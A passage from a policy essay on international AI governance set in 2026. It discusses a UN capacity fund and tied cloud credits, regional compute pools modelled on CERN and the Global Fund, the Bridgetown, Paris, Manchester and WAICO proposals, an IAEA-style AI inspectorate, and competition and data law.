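The most doubtful assumption is that the staff would stay. A foreign company could offer a good engineer several times the salary. When the fund closed, each government would have to pay $1.6 million a year to keep its institute open. The fund could pay all the salaries in the first year and a quarter less each year after that, which would cut its cost from $590 million to about $370 million. Governments would take over the salaries gradually, though some would probably still close their institutes.

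### Gifts that bring the customer back

Guterres also wants companies to contribute in kind, for example with training courses or computing credits, which are vouchers for a company's cloud service. An American scheme has already offered $10 million in government funding together with access to computing credits, according to *Project proposal for the “Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI)” initiative*, a notice from YÖK, Türkiye's higher education council.

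McNeil objects that such gifts from the dominant companies may deepen the dependence the fund is meant to reduce. Guterres's report does more to support this objection than to refute it. It describes one arrangement in which companies would sell their services at cost in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools".

Suppose Malawi's health ministry receives $1 million in credits and builds an appointment service around one company's database and model. The credits run out after two years, and moving the service elsewhere would cost $300,000. The company can then charge the ministry up to $300,000 more than a competitor would before switching would save the ministry money.

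Development agencies call this problem tied aid, which recipients have to spend on goods or services from the donor's country. The OECD has estimated that tying aid raises project costs by 15–30%, so $3 billion of tied money would buy as much as $2.3–2.6 billion of untied money. Credits are an extreme form of tied aid because recipients can spend them with only one company.

Still, donated credits may be better than nothing, and some uses are fairly safe. If Jacaranda Health used free credits to train its next Swahili model, it would keep the model when the credits ran out. Using credits to run a service that people rely on every day is more dangerous. The fund could therefore accept credits for training and testing models, and pay for daily services with money that the recipient can spend with any supplier.

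Grants could also require software that works on more than one cloud. The ministry could prove this most simply by moving the service to a second supplier for a week before the grant ends. If the move fails, the ministry can fix the problem while it still has money. Open-weight models would make the move easier because the ministry could keep using the same model, and it would not have to pay for a closed model's licence.

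Open data is harder to agree on. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, supports the fund in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), but also wants governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource and control how others mine it. If the fund made every dataset public, the largest companies could use it for free. But if each country kept its data to itself, Tanzania might have to pay again for Swahili test questions that Kenya already had. Countries could share test questions with one another's public institutes and charge companies for using training data. Keeping the questions from companies would also prevent them from training their models on the answers.

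### Sharing computers in a region

Participants at the November summit in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used for AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments, businesses and foundations would work together to give every country a basic amount of computing power. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested linking such access with regional training centres, multilingual datasets and a voluntary trust fund. UNCTAD proposes regional hubs for technical help and a global one modelled on the UN's climate technology centre. Global Issues reports that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity.

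Pooling helps with work that comes in bursts. Suppose ten countries have 310 chips each, and a training job would take one country a year on its own chips. If they put all 3,100 in one building and take turns using the whole pool, each country can finish the same job in a turn of about five weeks. Pooling helps less with a chatbot for patients, which has to run every day in every country.

A shared centre also creates a new chokepoint, because the host government could cut off its neighbours during a dispute. A treaty could give the centre the kind of legal protection embassies have, and members could keep copies of their models and data in a second country. Members would still need foreign chips to replace old ones, and American export rules might apply.

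### CERN and the health fund

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a successful example of sharing equipment. Its member states pay compulsory contributions according to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results.

An AI version of CERN could copy its contributions and votes, but it would not have CERN's dominant position. CERN has the world's largest particle accelerator partly because no company wants to build a bigger one. Its budget of more than a billion Swiss francs a year is tiny compared with what the cloud companies invest in AI. The accelerator started up in 2008 and CERN plans to use it, with upgrades, into the 2040s, whereas an AI centre would have to replace most of its equipment every few years. A ban on military work would also be hard to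 apply to a model that finds flaws in software. Shared ownership doesn't guarantee access for everyone either. In 2024, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, a non-member, because of the invasion of Ukraine.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is closer to the fund Guterres proposes, and his report uses it as a model. It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. National committees design the programmes, independent experts review them, and an inspector general investigates misuse of the money.

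The health fund's board has ten votes for donors and ten for recipient countries, charities and affected communities. A decision needs two thirds of each group, so any four members of either group can block it. If the donors to an AI fund wanted recipients to use only the donors' cloud services, four members of the recipient group could stop them under the same rule. They could not make the donors pay for an alternative, though, and a donor that lost the vote might give less next time.

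The health fund depends on voluntary pledges every three years. At its November 2025 summit it raised about $11 billion of its $18 billion target, even though the private sector committed a record $1.34 billion, according to The Global Fund. An AI fund would probably have more trouble persuading donors, because the lives it saved would be harder to count. Health programmes can also buy proven medicines from competing manufacturers, while the evidence for many AI tools is still mixed and a closed model has only one maker.

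A regional computing centre could combine CERN's compulsory contributions with the health fund's voting rule. If the centre cost $50 million a year and members paid half, a country with 4% of the region's income would owe $1 million. Outside donors would pay the other half and could block a bad plan. If they left, the members' contributions could still keep part of the centre running.

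## Proposals for common rules and new international bodies

A UN fund could pay engineers to test the AI their governments buy, but it couldn't make developers test their models before releasing them. In the autumn of 2026, several governments proposed common rules that might require such testing.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures and common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, along with basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that can't do all this alone. Guterres wanted governments to develop it within a year, Xinhua reported.

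The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems. This makes the framework easier to accept but leaves the independent oversight weak. Unless a treaty or national law gives overseers a right to information, they can examine only what a company chooses to show them, a problem the UN scientific panel already has.

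Common approaches to testing AI models could help low-income countries even if they weren't legally binding. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. If Norway and Malawi reported test results in the same way, a Malawian official could use a Norwegian team's findings without repeating its work, though she would still need somebody to test the model in Chichewa.

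It is hard to say who supports the framework. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*), but the organisers planned no negotiated text, so no government had to commit itself. The best indication of support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September. Its first signatories, 21 countries and the European Commission, wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). 32 states had signed by the time of the summit. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the appeal. The signatories may still prefer to pursue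 mandatory testing outside the UN.

### Paris and Manchester

Two weeks before Bridgetown, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered leaders and AI executives, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories included the leaders of Canada, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). By 23 November Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

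Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down any model under their control, including one still in training or used only internally. Covering unreleased models could matter a great deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic used such models to find the encryption weaknesses. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to report dangers. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let a country with no testing institute compare models.

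Some of the promises are easy to evade. Developers agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, so a company could sign without changing what it does. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

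Macron has proposed a way to put pressure on them. In his message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. Suppose that complying costs a company $100 million a year and that it keeps 20 cents of every dollar in sales. Complying is then worthwhile if the countries that demand it buy more than

$100 million ÷ 0.20 = $500 million

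of its services a year. At $20 per person, the European Union's 450 million people would spend $9 billion and Barbados's 300,000 would spend $6 million. Barbados could never impose such a condition alone. But once a company had met it for Europe, Barbados could ask for the same at little extra cost to the company.

European officials would first have to turn the principles into requirements they can check, such as a deadline for reporting incidents. They would also have trouble applying the condition to open-weight models, which people can download from abroad without buying anything.

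Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, plans to seek its own agreement on AI through the group, which consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). First, people must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and intervene. Second, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

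Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China. The G20's main advantage over the Paris Call is that both countries belong to it. But G20 declarations aren't binding, and because the group works by consensus, either country can insist on removing a sentence it dislikes.

Burnham wants an international agreement on AI regulation before a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He may fear that developers would avoid a country with stricter rules than its neighbours. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain is one of the few countries that could order a leading developer to report incidents. A working British law would also give other governments something to copy.

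### Shanghai and Washington

China has gone further in setting up an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, agreed to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty. However, a treaty can create an organisation without requiring much of its members, and WAICO's stated aims, to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, are very general.

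Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South. Its value to a country such as Laos will depend on what China provides. Laos can already download Chinese models, but it has no assurance that Chinese developers will publish the next ones. If China promised members continued access, they would gain some protection against a cut-off by either great power. If WAICO mostly helped Chinese companies sell cloud services, members would gain a second foreign supplier, which is still better than only one.

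The United States prefers to lead through its own laws and exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips and models to applications. That September his science adviser told the UN that the United States rejected central international control of AI. American officials still seem willing to discuss AI internationally as long as the result imposes no duties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks. In February 2026 the United States and China were among 86 countries that signed a summit declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

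Opponents of global rules have some good arguments. A single government can act within hours, as the United States did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June, while talks among 193 governments could take years. Some of those governments would also want rules that help them censor their citizens. But a country that buys the American AI package has no say in Washington's next order.

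| Proposal | Members | Legal force | Who checks compliance | Effect on informational power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgetown framework | Meant for all UN members | None; still a call for talks | Independent overseers, not yet chosen | Spreads the power to know what models can do |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders | Voluntary | Signatories, with some outside evaluators | Spreads the power to know about risks and incidents |
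| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | None; planned for 2027 | Independent experts, not yet chosen | Spreads the power to know about risks and incidents |
| WAICO | 29 founding signatories | Founding treaty | No inspectors announced | Could weaken the American power to withhold, but may strengthen China's |
| American exports | The United States and its customers | American law and contracts | The US government | Spreads use; the United States keeps the power to withhold |

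The plans from Bridgetown, Paris and Manchester are mostly about knowledge. None would stop a government from cutting off another country's access to a model, and none deals with what chatbots tell voters. Governments lose very little by sharing a warning about an accident, but the United States would lose a means of pressure if it guaranteed other countries access to its models.

### Whom to invite

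Small groups can agree faster partly because they leave out the countries that would object. The New Delhi declaration had 86 signatories and no firm commitments, while the Paris Call had far fewer signatories but contains some specific promises. Barbados has a vote in the UN General Assembly but no seat in the G20, even though an AI agent that breaks into a Barbadian bank may come from a G20 country.

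A safety agreement can work with very few countries. The United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters in 2025, so those two could limit the most dangerous training on their own. They could also agree to keep the strongest models to themselves, and nobody else would have a vote. Nighat Dad, a lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, made a similar point in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). She said that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments, but that the UN can speak up for everyone else.

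Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle what they can at home and leave cross-border problems to the UN. Her example of a job for the UN is monitoring AI incidents. This seems right, because a faulty agent that empties accounts in Kenya may later reach Peru, and a warning is more useful when more countries receive it. Tony Oweke, the former Kenyan negotiator, pointed out that any UN member can propose a resolution without waiting for the Assembly's review of its AI bodies. But he called persuading the United States to value the UN's work "an extremely uphill task".

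Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for a single forum. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expect several overlapping institutions to govern AI. They argue that AI is too varied for one body, since setting technical standards takes different skills from sharing out computing power or preventing an arms race. If one institution stalls, the others can continue.

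*Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues at Brookings, makes a related case for building on the ties that officials, companies and researchers already have through the G7, the OECD, standards bodies and the AI safety institutes. Kerry and colleagues prefer this approach because experts who meet often can revise a test within months, while a central UN body would probably move more slowly. The Paris signatories also plan to use an existing network of AI testing institutes.

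Both approaches suit countries with many diplomats. A foreign ministry with one AI specialist can't follow talks in Geneva, Paris and Shanghai and at the G20 all at once. Powerful states can also choose the least demanding forum, as the United States did when it signed in New Delhi but not in Paris. A small group could write the tests while the UN published the results, translated them and let any country report a problem. The specialist could then find the results in one place, but would still have little influence over which tests the group chose.

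### An inspectorate for AI

Some people want an international body that can inspect AI systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with nuclear power stations don't secretly build bombs. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the most powerful AI would probably need a similar body, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

In countries under full IAEA inspection, the government declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, attach seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declaration. These inspections failed in Iraq, which hid a weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept it, usually with 24 hours' notice. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the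 Security Council.

AI inspectors could start by counting chips. Nvidia and other suppliers would report their customers, and data centre owners would declare their chips and largest training runs. Suppose inspectors wanted to find every run of 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so to finish in 90 days a developer would need

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 90) ≈ 320,000 chips.

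That is about 1.6% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the chips were all in one place, they would use roughly 450 megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. But a developer could divide the work among several sites, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is about twice this number.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same snapshots. Nobody has yet tried this across a country's data centres.

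Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink each year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough. If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given AI ability by two thirds every year, the 320,000 chips needed now would fall to about 36,000 after two years, and inspectors would have to watch more and more buildings. They would also have little hope of tracking finished models, since a thief can carry one away on a few disks.

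Companies would refuse to hand over their models, their training methods or their customers' conversations. Governments would refuse visits to military computers and, as with the UN panel, would fear leaks about models that find weaknesses in encryption. Inspectors could meet some of these objections by taking away only the results of their tests. The IAEA's protocol similarly lets a country conceal commercial secrets if inspectors can still answer the question they came to settle.

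The countries with the most advanced AI are a bigger obstacle. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and accept only the inspections they volunteer for, while other members accept full inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which are the hardest to compel and can both veto Security Council action.

An AI inspectorate would therefore have to offer companies and governments something. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries that gave up nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI inspectorate could offer companies one set of tests that every member accepts, instead of forty regulators to satisfy separately. It could offer smaller countries early warnings and, if the supplier governments agreed, guaranteed access to models. The United States and China would each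 learn whether the other was training a dangerous model. That may not interest them much while the United States expects to stay ahead and China hopes to catch up. A serious accident could change this, just as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program changed nuclear inspection.

### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies able to get a licence. The companies' conduct gives his argument some support. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency. Stokel-Walker reports that in 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier", and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without giving details.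 A joint slowdown would keep the leading companies ahead, but they would also lose sales from the models they postponed, so their motives may be mixed.

The cost of compliance is a stronger reason for concern than the executives' motives, because it could force small companies to close even if the rule doesn't mention them. If compliance costs $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend all of it.

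A central licensing body could itself become dangerous. Governments that dislike criticism might refuse licences to chatbots that repeat it. The body would hold details of the most dangerous models, which spy agencies would want. One government might eventually take control of its leadership and use the body to block rivals.

Lawmakers can protect small developers by imposing heavier duties on more capable models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A 2025 California law reserves its heaviest duties for developers that pass 10²⁶ calculations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A non-profit that adapts a small model to Swahili would stay far below both thresholds. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because more efficient training lets developers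 build dangerous models with fewer calculations. A better rule would also cover any model that shows certain dangerous abilities in tests, such as building a working attack on a hospital's software.

The power of a central body is harder to limit. It is probably safest to let it inspect and report but leave licensing to national regulators. It could publish its tests, votes and reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. Seats could rotate as they do on the IAEA's 35-member board, where the whole membership elects 22 countries for two-year terms and the outgoing board chooses the other 13, largely for their nuclear technology. Developers could appeal to judges outside the body, who would have to rule within weeks because a young company might run out of money during a year-long case.

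These safeguards address Howard's worry about small developers better than they address the fear of capture. A government strong enough to take over the inspectorate could also ignore the rules on seats and appeals. However, it would gain much less from taking over a body that can't license models and keeps no copies of them.

### Competition law and data rights

National laws may do more than any UN body to spread power over information, because courts can give orders to companies. Lina Khan, who then led the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in 2023 that existing laws against monopoly and fraud already applied to AI. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Data protection law can work faster. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI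 suspend ChatGPT there. The service returned about a month later with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

Competition law can't fully replace international rules. It can't protect a country from an order that covers every American supplier, and it doesn't reveal what an unreleased model can do. A competition authority might even prevent developers from agreeing to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to delay products looks much like a cartel.

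National law also works best for large markets. In 2024 Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the next year. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. A country of more than 200 million people can take that risk more easily than Barbados or Malawi. But Malawi belongs to COMESA, a bloc of 21 African states with a joint competition authority. If that authority required chatbot companies to let customers take their data to a competitor, Malawians would gain a right that their government would struggle to win alone.
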